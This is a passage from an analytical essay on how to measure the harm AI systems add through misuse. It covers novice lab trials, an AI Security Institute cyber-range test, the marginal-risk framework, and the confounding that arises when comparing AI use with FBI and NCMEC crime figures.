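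Companies also make judgments that go beyond their trials. In the system card for Mythos 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic wrote that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Such attackers already have trained staff and equipment, so we would learn little about them from a trial with undergraduates.

### How quickly a null result ages

Some people thought the laboratory trial confirmed that biology depends on tacit knowledge, which people gain only by doing the work. If so, better models would not help novices much. Others thought the models of 2025 weren't good enough yet.

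*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) found support for the second view. The team, from RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, examined the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models, concentrating on the one core task where the AI group had done slightly worse. That task begins with choosing materials and a method, which a person can do entirely on a computer, where a chatbot should be most useful.

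Only 29 people in the AI group could have succeeded in their final attempts, because 27 others used the wrong materials and another four used the wrong method. Twelve of the 29 completed the task, or 41 percent. Hong's team had counted 56 people as having chosen the right materials, which lowered the success rate to 21 percent and made the manual work look like the main obstacle. But many of them had requested several materials, only some of them correct, and then used the wrong ones.

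If all 60 people in the AI group who requested materials had made the right choice and then succeeded at the 41 percent rate, roughly 25 of the group's 77 members would have completed the task. That is about 32 percent, compared with the 16 percent of the AI group and 18 percent of the internet group who actually did. The true figure is probably lower, because people who recognised bad advice may also have been better at the manual work. Participants would still have had to complete the other two core tasks.

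Wrong advice can do more damage than no advice. In *AI advice suppresses people’s willingness to say “I don’t know”*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) report five experiments with 3,132 people, using difficult questions chosen or set up so that the AI would be wrong. People with access to the AI answered more of the questions but were correct about a third as often as people without it, and they were nearly twice as confident. In a task with several steps, a single confident error from a model could therefore cancel out the help it gives on other steps. A later model that is only slightly better overall, but no longer makes that error, could turn a null result into a large effect.

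Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that held the participants back, and that they handle badly written questions much better. Only another trial could show how many more novices would succeed with the newer models' advice, but the finding casts doubt on the forecasters' predictions. After seeing the trial's results, they expected 7 percent of an AI group to complete the core tasks if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11 percent in 2030.

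Trials are slow compared with the pace of new model releases. Four new frontier models appeared while the laboratory trial was running, according to one of its co-authors, writing for the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026). The results came out six months after the last session. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and the co-author considers skilled staff a greater constraint than money. The co-author proposes running such trials about twice a year, with quicker automated tests in between, but concedes that this only makes sense when a company can reverse a release. If a trial reveals a danger, a company can tighten the safeguards on a model that runs on its own servers, but not on an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

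### A hacking test with no human participants

In computer security, researchers can test a model without a novice. On 1 December 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from its hardest cyber range, a simulated company network that a model tries to break into. Unlike earlier ranges, it did not include a weakness for models to find, and it followed many of the practices that security experts recommend. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke in without human help in every run they completed.

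| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

These figures come from *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), which also reports that the institute spent five months preparing the range and expected it to last much longer. A test of GPT-5.6 Sol alone would have produced a null result, which the next model in the table would have overturned. Twelve successes in 12 runs give a confidence interval of about 74 to 100 percent for the success rate, so 12 runs are enough to establish that GPT-6.2 Astra usually succeeds on this network.

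The result is important for judging uplift. The novices in the laboratory were limited by having to understand and carry out the model's advice, but a person who knows nothing about hacking doesn't have to do either if the model does the work itself. Such a person has almost no chance of breaking into a well-defended network alone, so the uplift could be nearly as large as the model's success rate.

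But the test had no comparison group, so we can't tell how often a skilled attacker would have got in without AI. AISI also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which a member of the public would first have to get past. The range was a single simulated network, and AISI had warned that its earlier ranges were easier targets than real networks. A criminal also needs to choose a victim, make money from the break-in and avoid arrest, and the test covered none of these steps.

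A success rate per run also doesn't show how many runs people would start. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects AI to have little effect on what hostile groups want, but to make them faster, more efficient and able to operate on a larger scale. If that is right, much of the additional harm would come from the same attackers making more attempts. A median cost of $168 is unlikely to deter many of them.

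### From success at a task to harm in the world

For AI, N in the switching formula, N(p1 − s × p2), is the number of people who would attempt harm with the AI system, p1 is their chance of success with it, s is the share who would still attempt harm without it, and p2 is their chance of success through other channels. A trial estimates p1 from the AI group and p2 from the internet group. It can't estimate N or s, because the researchers decide how many people take part and assign everyone in the internet group to attempt the task without AI, which in effect sets s to 1.

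Restricting access to AI could therefore reduce harm even if a trial finds no uplift. Suppose that 1,000 people would attempt something harmful with AI, and that their chance of success is 6 percent with or without it. A trial would correctly find no uplift. A restriction would prevent nothing if all 1,000 carried on without AI, but it would prevent 30 of the 60 successful attempts if half of them gave up. Under the induction hypothesis, some would give up, but a trial that recruits its participants in advance can't test this.

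A large uplift can also go with a much smaller increase in forecast harm. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters how likely it was that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. The median forecast was 0.3 percent. The forecasters then imagined that a new trial had found a success rate of 25 percent with AI and 5 percent without it. With that fivefold uplift, the median forecast rose to 0.7 percent, a little more than double.

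We can roughly infer how much of the risk the forecasters tied to novices' success in the laboratory. Suppose that a share x of the original risk rises in proportion to that success and the rest stays the same. A fivefold uplift then gives a risk of 0.3 × (1 + 4x) percent, which equals 0.7 percent if x is one third. The forecasters also put the risk at 1.3 percent if half of the participants in a trial succeeded, ten times as many as the 5 percent in the comparison, which implies a similar x of 0.37. They seem to have thought that about two-thirds of the original risk comes from sources that a trial with novices doesn't measure, such as accidents and trained scientists. These are opinions about an event with no recent precedent, but they are the only figures here that link uplift to harm.

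Even p1 and p2 may be different for people who intend harm. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and all the materials, which an attacker would have to obtain. But an attacker could work for longer than eight weeks, ask other people for help and practise using the models. The researchers caution against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case.

We can learn little about s from the volunteers' attendance records. In the internet group, 64 of 76 people came to at least 35 of the 39 sessions, as did 64 of 77 in the AI group, so not having AI didn't cause people to give up. But the participants were paid an hourly wage and a bonus for completing the study, and what they were doing was legal. Someone planning a crime alone, with no pay and a risk of prison, might give up much sooner without a chatbot's help, or might not give up at all.

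## Separating one AI system from other routes to the same help

The volunteers in the Boston laboratory trial had access to either several leading AI models or none. Outside a trial, nearly everyone with an internet connection has access to some AI, and someone who loses access to one chatbot can usually get similar help elsewhere. Researchers who study the effect of access therefore have to decide what to compare it with, and people often use the same name for two quite different comparisons.

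### All AI access and one more system

The total effect of AI access is the difference between the harm people do now and the harm they would do if nobody had AI. The marginal effect of one system is the difference it makes to that harm when people can still use search, books, other models and human helpers.

Suppose five companies each offer an AI system, and all five systems are equally good at helping with a certain kind of fraud. Without AI there would be 100 such frauds a year, and with at least one of these systems available there are 180. If one company withdraws its system, its users move to the other four and the number stays at 180. Each company can therefore correctly say that its own system adds no frauds, although the five systems together add 80.

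*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) is an attempt to measure the total effect of AI. Its models estimate the risk from crimes such as phishing and ransomware twice, first assuming that attackers make no significant use of AI, then assuming that every attacker in the scenario uses it fully. A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), bases the first estimate on historical frequencies, past cases and expert judgement. Both papers call the difference between the two estimates "marginal risk", which is also the usual term for the effect of one additional system.

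*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* offers clearer names. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI, such as one with only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. The paper reviewed AI companies' safety policies and found that they did not consistently specify which baseline they used.

Results from a single test can support very different conclusions depending on the baseline. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it tested the model's practical knowledge of biology relevant to weapons. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), the model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, and other leading open-weight models did about as well, so the release added little beyond those models.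 But the best models on this test scored within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts, so AI as a whole may have added a great deal compared with having no AI.

### The marginal risk framework

The idea of judging a model by what it adds to existing risks comes from Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They wanted to know how much open-weight models increase misuse beyond what closed models, web search and other existing technology allow. A model adds no risk, for example, by repeating biological facts from Wikipedia. They set out six steps for assessing the added risk, adapted from computer security, and worked through two examples.

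| Step | Finding flaws in software automatically | Fake sexual images of real people |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat and who is behind it | Individual hackers, small groups and states | Individuals and online groups, who target people they know and public figures |
| 2. Describe the risk without open models | Attackers already had automated tools | People already made such images, and one automated service had produced over 100,000 |
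| 3. Describe the existing defences | Defenders search for flaws too, and companies pay people to report them | Online platforms remove images that victims report |
| 4. Look for evidence of added risk | No known case of criminals succeeding with open models | Many real cases, and the images became easier for non-experts to make |
| 5. Ask how easily defences could adapt | Fairly easily, because defenders can use the same models | With difficulty, because the models run on ordinary devices |
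| 6. State the assumptions | Defenders will keep their access to the best tools and invest in using them | People will go on misusing models that are already public |

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models added little risk in the first example and considerable risk in the second. The second and third steps make the assessment marginal by establishing how much harm would happen anyway and how much of any new harm existing defences would stop. The fifth step accounts for defenders' responses, which a simple before-and-after comparison would miss.

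They also applied the six steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete. They added that an incomplete study isn't necessarily wrong, but it can't show by itself that open models increase the risk. By the same reasoning, it can't show that the risk is low.

The answers also go out of date. In 2024, Kapoor's team knew of no evidence that criminals had used open models to find software flaws. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported for Anthropic, in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, that by September 2026 an open-weight model could build complete cyberattacks without human help. Defenders have better models too, so the marginal risk may or may not have grown, but the 2024 assessment is too old to rely on.

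Kapoor and colleagues don't present the framework as a complete guide to releasing models. It has no step for weighing added risk against added benefit, and it can't be used to assess threats that nobody has thought of yet. They also advise against assuming that a closed release is safe, because a company's filters may fail. A comparison between an open and a closed release should account for how well the closed system's safeguards work in practice.

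### The dispute over what to count as already available

The framework quickly became influential. By January 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described a high-level consensus that the risks of openness should be judged in marginal terms, so that restrictions are proportionate. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) use marginal risk to decide how much testing a model needs. They propose the most intensive testing for models more capable than any closed system, and simpler checks for models well below the frontier. Z.AI, one of the two organisations behind their framework, releases open-weight models and so benefits from lighter checks. But their framework also asks developers to test what a well-resourced group could get out of a model by altering it, which is stricter than testing the model as released. Tse and colleagues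 concede that most evaluations still don't compare a model systematically with the alternatives.

Commentators apply the same reasoning to closed models. Uren argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (June 2026) that debating restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos had little point when freely available models were catching up.

AI companies have applied the argument to their own safeguards. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues found in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (2025) that the safety policies of at least six companies referred, explicitly or implicitly, to competitors' models. Anthropic's policy at the time said that it might lower its safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protection, because the added risk from Anthropic's own model would be small. OpenAI's policy had a similar clause but required the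 company's safeguards to remain stronger than the other developer's.

Williams and colleagues list conditions that must hold for lower safeguards to leave total misuse unchanged. Would-be offenders must already know about the less protected model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. If people don't know about the other model or find it hard to use, s in the switching formula (the share who would still attempt the harm without the system) is below 1, or p2 (their chance of success by other means) is below p1. If two models together are more useful than either alone, a second model raises the chance of success even for someone who already has the first. Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold. Companies also struggle to judge a competitor's model, since they often can't see all of its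 safeguards.

Their argument is even stronger for accidents. A person in crisis who gets harmful advice from a chatbot probably didn't seek out the one with the weakest safeguards. If a popular company weakens its safeguards, more people are exposed to such advice, whatever its competitors do.

Another objection is that small increases accumulate. Suppose that each new model adds 5 percent to the risk from the models already available. A developer could reasonably call each increase small, but after 15 such releases the risk would have doubled. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) raises the same concern about shifting baselines, and *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it a "slippery slope" to judge each open-weight release only against the previous one. The *International AI Safety Report* recommends first setting a tolerable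 level of total risk. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says fixed standards could hold back a careful developer while others proceed with weaker safeguards.

*marginal risk is bs*, a forum post, goes further and rejects the concept of marginal risk. It argues that other people's recklessness doesn't excuse one's own, and that a developer can pass any test of marginal risk by taking smaller steps. The post also assumed that with three to ten developers, each must account for at least a tenth of the total risk. A commenter pointed out that this doesn't follow when any one developer would be enough to cause the harm, and the author agreed. In the fraud example, five systems together cause 80 additional frauds, but the marginal effect of each is zero.

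Courts have faced the same problem. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who is exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause disease. Each mine's owner can argue that the worker would have become ill anyway, yet some legal systems would hold all of them liable.

Much of this dispute is about who is making the decision. A company that can change only its own model needs to know that model's marginal effect, as long as its choice doesn't influence other companies. But if its competitors reason the same way, each company may lower its safeguards because it expects the others to, a danger *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) identifies. A government that can restrict all five systems at once could prevent all 80 frauds, so five accurate reports that each system adds nothing would badly mislead it.

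*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* also recommends stating marginal risk in absolute numbers because, as with guns, a ratio alone doesn't show how many people are affected.

### How other channels distort a study

Suppose that access to an AI system triples a person's risk of committing a certain fraud, from 10 to 30 per 100,000 a year. A researcher compares people who have the system with people who don't. But 60 percent of those without it get equally good help from another model or a knowledgeable friend, so their risk is also 30. The average risk in the supposedly unexposed group is

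0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 30 = 22 per 100,000.

The researcher finds a risk ratio of about 1.4 (30 ÷ 22) instead of 3, and a risk difference of 8 per 100,000 instead of 20.

If R is the true ratio and q is the share of the unexposed group with equal help elsewhere, then

observed ratio = R ÷ (1 + q(R − 1)).

However large R is, the observed ratio can't exceed 1 ÷ q, which is about 1.7 when q is 60 percent. A system that multiplied the risk a hundredfold would then appear to have a weaker effect than a handgun purchase had in Cummings and Koepsell's study, where the ratio was 1.9.

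A researcher who knows q can correct the estimate by solving for R:

R = observed ratio × (1 − q) ÷ (1 − q × observed ratio).

The correction is very sensitive to errors in q, so a rough guess about how many people have other help is not good enough. With the observed ratio of 30 ÷ 22, the true ratio is 3 if q is 60 percent, but 2.1 if q is 50 percent and 9 if q is 70 percent.

The low ratio of 1.4 does not measure the total effect of AI, but it may be close to the marginal effect. Suppose the system's users have the same alternatives as everyone else. If the company withdraws the system, 60 percent of them still have equal help and 40 percent have none, so their average risk falls from 30 to 22. The actual fall would probably be smaller, because people who lose a system may look for a replacement. If half of those without an alternative find one, the risk falls only to 26.

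The error can also go the other way, because people who use one channel tend to use several. Suppose the system has no effect, while other channels triple the risk from 10 to 30 per 100,000. If 80 percent of the system's users also use those channels, their average risk is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 30, or 26 per 100,000. If only 30 percent of non-users do, their average risk is 16. The researcher finds a ratio of 1.6, which is due entirely to the other channels.

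A person who already intends to commit fraud may try every source of help they can find. The number of sources someone uses is then partly a sign of intention, so adjusting for the other sources won't fully remove the reverse causation.

### Measuring help from every channel

Researchers should start by recording every source of help available to each person in a study, including AI systems, search, books and other people. They need dates and model versions as well, because the same product may be much more capable six months later. They should also separate what people used from what they could have used, because someone who relied on one chatbot but had three others available would lose little if that chatbot disappeared.

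A company's own logs can't provide this record, because a user who moves to another company's model looks the same as one who has given up. The trials with internet-only control groups avoided the problem by blocking AI tools, which observational studies can't do.

With a full record, researchers can define exposure as the best help a person could reach for a given task, rather than as access to a particular product. A person who loses one of two equally good systems has the same exposure as before. Models that don't refuse harmful requests are freely available, according to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), so a person can still be exposed after one system refuses.

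The best help a person can get from AI depends on the person as well as on the models. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and groups with resources comparable to an AI developer's. The largest open-weight models need expensive hardware and technical skill to run, so a release that gives a professional team excellent help may be no use to a novice until someone else makes it easy to use. Price matters too, particularly for crimes that people commit many times. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the open-weight models it tested were much cheaper to run than closed models of similar ability.

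Defining exposure this way may leave hardly anyone unexposed. The few people who can't reach a capable model probably differ from everyone else in age, income and time spent online, all of which may affect how likely they are to commit a crime with a computer and how likely they are to get caught. Comparing people who have good help with people who have slightly better help avoids some of this confounding, but the difference in harm will be smaller and harder to detect.

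Researchers can then tabulate harm by combinations of channels. The table continues the fraud example, with risks per 100,000 people a year.

| | No other good help | Other good help |
|---|---|---|
| Without the system | 10 | 30 |
| With the system, if one channel can replace the other | 30 | 30 |
| With the system, if the channels work better together | 30 | 45 |

For people with no other good help, the system triples the risk under either assumption. For people who already have good help, it adds nothing if one channel can simply replace the other, and raises the risk by half if the channels work better together. A single ratio for all users would mix these effects, so it would depend on how many users have other help. For someone in the right-hand column of the table, removing every channel would lower the risk from 30 or 45 to 10, while removing only the system would leave it at 30.

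Williams and colleagues cite research in which people could do more harm by combining models than by using any single one, so researchers shouldn't assume that channels are interchangeable. But five channels that each person either has or lacks make 32 combinations. At 10 to 30 frauds per 100,000 people a year, a study of a million people would record 100 to 300 frauds in a year, an average of only three to nine per combination. Researchers will usually have to group channels by how useful they are for the task, and a poor grouping would again treat dissimilar channels as interchangeable.

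Researchers can also compare crimes that depend on abilities only the new system has with crimes for which web search was already sufficient. If the system increases harm, the first kind should become more common after its release. The second kind should change much less, so it can serve as a negative control. Suppose the first kind rises by 40 percent and the second by 15 percent. The 15 percent may reflect a recession or better reporting, and dividing 1.40 by 1.15 leaves an increase of about 22 percent that the system might explain.

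This calculation has the same weakness as using suicides by other means to check a study of guns. If offenders give up the old crime for the new one, the old crime becomes less common and the calculation exaggerates the system's effect on total harm. If the system also makes the old crime faster to commit, the calculation removes part of the real effect. Researchers should therefore report the change in the two crimes combined as well as the ratio between them.

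The comparison also requires tasks that only one system can do, and those are getting harder to find. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) measures tasks by how long they would take a person. In September 2026, closed and open-weight models could both do tasks of less than eight hours. Closed models could also do tasks of eight to 12 hours, and Mozilla estimates that open-weight models become able to do these about four months later.

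### How long one system stays ahead

A new closed model can provide a clear contrast only until an open-weight model or another company's closed model matches it. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, using an index that combines many general tests. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that the closed model Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model was 177 days behind.

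The 93-day figure includes the 29 days that had passed since Kimi's release. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. The 64-day figure is the relevant one for a study of Claude Fable 5.1, because after that time anyone with suitable hardware could download and run a model with similar general performance. The gap then grows until the next open-weight release, so an estimate depends on the day a researcher makes it.

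The gap is longer in cybersecurity. In an October 2026 analysis for the research group Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found that the best open-weight model performed at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. In the summer AISI had estimated a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. These figures don't show that the gap widened again in the autumn, because the two organisations used different tests. AISI's estimate also didn't yet reflect how long open-weight models would take to match the large improvement in closed models in April 2026.

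There is no obvious trend in general ability either. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average gap behind the frontier of three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. Estimates also depend on which tests researchers choose. *How far behind are open models?*, which compared results on 17 tests, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can prepare a model for a public test, deliberately or not, so general indexes may make open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they are on unfamiliar work. A researcher studying one kind of misuse needs to know the gap in the abilities that misuse requires.

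A few months of exclusive access can still matter. Fasano and colleagues reported that a downloadable model had strong abilities in building cyberattacks five months after Anthropic announced a closed model with such abilities. Anthropic had restricted the closed model to selected organisations, which used the time to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Uren was right that the restriction couldn't keep the ability scarce for long, but it gave defenders a head start. Restricted releases like this one can also serve as natural experiments.

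Researchers, though, would have only a few months of data, whereas the gun studies followed handgun buyers for years. Suppose that police record 400 cases a year of some crime and that a new AI system raises the rate by 20 percent. Over three months, police would expect to record 100 cases without the system and 120 with it. Chance alone typically moves a count of 100 up or down by about 10, so the increase would be barely detectable. Over six and a half months, they would expect 217 cases without the system and 260 with it, a difference nearly three times the typical chance variation. For a crime with only 40 cases a year, the same 20 percent increase would add about four cases to an expected 22 over the longer period, too few to distinguish from chance.

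These calculations assume that everyone starts using the system on the day of its release and that victims report crimes immediately. But people may take weeks to adopt a new model, and victims of fraud and cyberattacks may take months to notice what happened. By the time they report it, people in the comparison group may have equally good help from an open-weight model. Its developer can't recall downloaded copies, so researchers can't restore the original difference between the groups.

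*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still describes the additional risk of open-weight models over closed ones as unclear. To measure it, researchers would have to record, before a release, where people get help and how often harm usually occurs, because they can't reliably reconstruct either afterwards.

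## Comparing countries or years by AI use and recorded harm

The cheapest way to study AI misuse is to compare places, because the data are free. A researcher takes published estimates of how many people use AI in each country or state and checks whether they rise with published figures for fraud, cyberattacks or abusive imagery. Hemenway and Miller did much the same with handguns and suicide. American states with more AI use seem to have more reported internet crime.

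### Measures of AI use

Microsoft publishes an index of AI use that covers 147 economies, according to MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026). It estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product in a given period, from anonymised records of activity on Microsoft's own software. In the first quarter of 2026, the United Arab Emirates ranked first, at 70.1 percent, and the United States 21st, at 31.3 percent, according to Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). The world average was 17.8 percent. By the second quarter, the American figure had reached 33.0 percent and the world average 18.8 percent, according to *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家.

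The index is least reliable for some countries that are important to a study of cyberattacks. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) warns of limited coverage in Russia, Iran and parts of China, and in 2025 the FBI issued alerts about hackers linked to each of those governments. Some other countries have too little data for their own estimate, so Microsoft gives them a regional average.

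Anthropic publishes a separate index of how much people use its Claude models. In the September 2025 edition, 1 percent higher income per person went with 0.7 percent higher use, so a country twice as rich as another would have about 1.6 times the use. Anthropic (2026) found that income still explained the differences in use between countries well, and that use was becoming more similar across American states.

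*Measuring AI Diffusion Across U.S. Geographies* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates AI use in American states and counties by combining Microsoft's records with each county's age structure, its mix of urban and rural areas, and estimates for neighbouring counties. It came out in May 2026, so researchers have had these figures for only a few months.

All these indices measure use rather than access. Someone in Mississippi who has never tried a chatbot can open one in minutes, so two states may differ widely in use but hardly at all in access. The indices also mostly count people who use the big online services, so they would probably miss a criminal who runs an open-weight model on a private computer.

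### Measures of harm

Americans report online crime to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts 1,008,597 complaints, with losses of $20.9 billion. In 2025 the FBI began marking complaints as AI-related, and it found 22,364 of these, with losses of $893 million.

For sexual images of children, the main American count comes from the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which takes reports from companies and the public. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* records 21.3 million reports, of which 1.5 million had some link to generative AI.

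Cyberattacks are harder to count. The FBI received 3,611 complaints about ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays), with losses of only $32 million. That figure usually leaves out lost business and repairs, and some victims report no loss. AI incident databases cover many kinds of harm, but their compilers rely heavily on news stories, so the number of entries depends partly on what journalists report.

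### Ten states compared

Misra and colleagues name the five states with the highest AI use and five with low use. The table lists these ten states with the FBI's figures for 2025, per 100,000 residents.

| | Complaints | Losses ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| **High AI use** | | |
| Maryland | 310.1 | 6.2 |
| Utah | 279.8 | 5.5 |
| Texas | 308.8 | 5.8 |
| Virginia | 285.1 | 5.4 |
| New Jersey | 216.2 | 6.9 |
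| *Average* | *280.0* | *6.0* |
| **Low AI use** | | |
| West Virginia | 238.3 | 5.2 |
| Maine | 204.1 | 4.0 |
| Montana | 228.7 | 4.6 |
| Mississippi | 172.1 | 2.6 |
| Vermont | 245.1 | 4.1 |
| *Average* | *217.7* | *4.1* |

The high-use states had 29 percent more complaints per resident and 44 percent higher losses. Washington, D.C., has the highest AI use in the country, at 40.6 percent according to AllMind's *America’s new AI map shows something surprising*, and the highest rates of both complaints and losses.

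Complaints that mention AI are too few to explain the gap between the two groups of states. The gap is 62 per 100,000, while there were fewer than 7 such complaints per 100,000 Americans in 2025. Either a great deal of AI-assisted crime goes unrecognised and happens mostly in the high-use states, or the two groups differ in some other way.

Counties where more people use AI also differ in ways that could affect recorded harm. AI use averages 32.9 percent in metropolitan counties and 16.2 percent in rural ones, and is higher where more people are aged 18 to 24. Misra's team tested how well such traits predict AI use by removing each state from their model in turn and predicting its counties from national patterns alone. For larger counties, the predictions had a correlation of 0.88 with the full estimates, so they accounted for about 77 percent of the variation. Comparing counties by AI use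 therefore largely compares young, urban places with older, rural ones. People in the young, urban places may also shop and invest online more, and know better where to report a crime.

Adjusting for age and urban living removes most of the differences in AI use between counties. In the smallest counties, such as Harding County, New Mexico, which has 635 people, it removes nearly all of them, because the estimates there come almost entirely from those traits and from neighbouring counties. Misra and colleagues say readers should not take their estimates "as causal claims".

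Comparisons of countries have a further problem, because Microsoft adjusts its index for how many people are online. Suppose that in every country 30 percent of internet users use AI and 1 percent lose money to online fraud each year. If 90 percent of people are online, 27 percent of the population uses AI and 900 people per 100,000 lose money. If 66 percent are online, about 20 percent of the population uses AI and 660 people per 100,000 lose money. Fraud is then 36 percent more common in the country with more AI use, even though AI has no effect on it. The rates of internet access in this example are close to Microsoft's figures of 90.1 percent for the Global North and 65.7 percent for the Global South.

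The result can also depend on which measure of harm a researcher picks. AI use is 35.4 percent in Texas and 34.1 percent in California (Lichtenberg, 2026, *America's new AI map shows something surprising*). Texas has slightly more complaints per resident (309 compared with 296 per 100,000), but California's losses per resident are 62 percent higher.

Some of the FBI's figures contradict one another. The FBI lists Oregon's losses from all internet crime as $193 million, but its losses from crime involving cryptocurrency, which should be part of that total, as $546 million. Using the larger figure would move Oregon from 27th to second in losses per resident, behind Washington, D.C. One error of that size could change the result of a comparison of ten states.

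A better test would repeat the comparison with complaint rates from 2021, before ChatGPT came out. If the same five states already had about 29 percent more complaints than the other five, AI use didn't create the gap.

### What an AI label measures

A researcher might count crimes labelled as AI-related instead of relying on usage indices. The FBI applies its label to any complaint that refers to AI, so the count could include someone who lost money to a firm that falsely promised AI-powered trading, even if the fraudster never used AI. It would miss someone who sent money after a long exchange with a chatbot they thought was a person.

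The number of crimes labelled as involving AI can therefore rise because people learn to recognise or suspect AI. Suppose that fraudsters use AI in 3,000 frauds every year. If 5 percent of the victims mention AI in the first year and 15 percent in the second, the labelled count triples from 150 to 450 while the number of AI frauds stays the same.

Complaints that mentioned AI accounted for $632 million of the $8.6 billion lost to investment fraud. The small share may mean that many victims don't realise AI was involved, as the FBI infers, or that most investment fraud involved no AI.

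Crimes labelled as AI-related also look more serious than they are. The average loss was about $39,900 in AI-related complaints and $20,700 in all complaints, partly because investment fraud, which is unusually costly, made up 19 percent of AI-related complaints and 7 percent of all complaints. Within investment fraud, the averages were much closer, at $145,000 and $119,000. In romance fraud, victims who mentioned AI lost less on average than victims as a whole ($30,000 compared with $40,000).

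Counting only the cyberattacks labelled as AI-related may miss most of AI's effect. THE Journal's *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (2026) summarises research, much of it from security companies, that found AI speeding up attacks without replacing the usual methods, such as phishing and stolen passwords. An investigator who finds a stolen password has little reason to record AI as part of the cause.

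NCMEC's figures depend heavily on who labels the files. Between 2023 and 2025, its staff identified more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-made, while the companies that submitted files had marked only about 11,000. The yearly count also depends on which reports are included. The total of 1.5 million AI-linked reports for 2025 contains 1.1 million from Amazon, which had found suspected abuse images in data for training AI. Those reports included no usable information about an offender or victim. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* instead gives "more than 400,000" for the year. The count for 2024 was 67,000, so AI-linked reports rose 22-fold using the first total for 2025, or sixfold using the second.

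The share of crimes labelled as involving AI is a convenient measure of AI access, but it has the same flaw as the share of suicides by gun when used to measure gun ownership. Suppose two states each have 20 AI-labelled frauds per 100,000 people. The first has 200 frauds per 100,000 in total, and the second has 400 because a gang that uses no AI is active there. The labelled share is 10 percent in the first state and 5 percent in the second, so greater AI access appears to go with less fraud.

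### Offenders and victims in different places

A person who dies by gun suicide usually lives in the same state as the gun, but fraudsters often live in a different country from their victims. The FBI reports that Americans lost $7.2 billion to cryptocurrency investment fraud in 2025, about a third of all reported losses. It also reports that criminal organisations in Southeast Asia run most of this fraud, using trafficking victims as forced labour. If AI makes those workers more productive, the additional losses appear in the figures for California or Texas, where AI use may not have changed.

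Counting the losses in the offenders' country wouldn't solve the problem, because a national index of AI use mostly reflects office workers and students. A scam compound can use AI heavily in a country where few other people do.

IC3 also publishes tables for each state that count suspects as well as victims. Alabama's tables show about 9,900 victims and 3,200 suspects. AI-related complaints had 191 victims and 57 suspects, and ransomware complaints had 33 victims and one suspect. The suspect count includes anyone whom a complainant anywhere said was in Alabama, so these suspects aren't necessarily the people who targeted Alabama's victims. Complainants also may not know where the offender is, or may have believed a lie about it.

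Child-protection figures have the same mismatch. NCMEC found that 77 percent of its 2025 reports involved users outside the United States and 9 percent involved users inside it, with the location unknown for the rest. Comparing its yearly total with American AI use would therefore match one country's exposure with harm from all over the world.

International comparisons based on FBI complaints are no better. The FBI's table lists 7,479 complaints from Canada, 5,764 from Japan and 4,106 from Britain, but most victims abroad have no reason to complain to an American agency.

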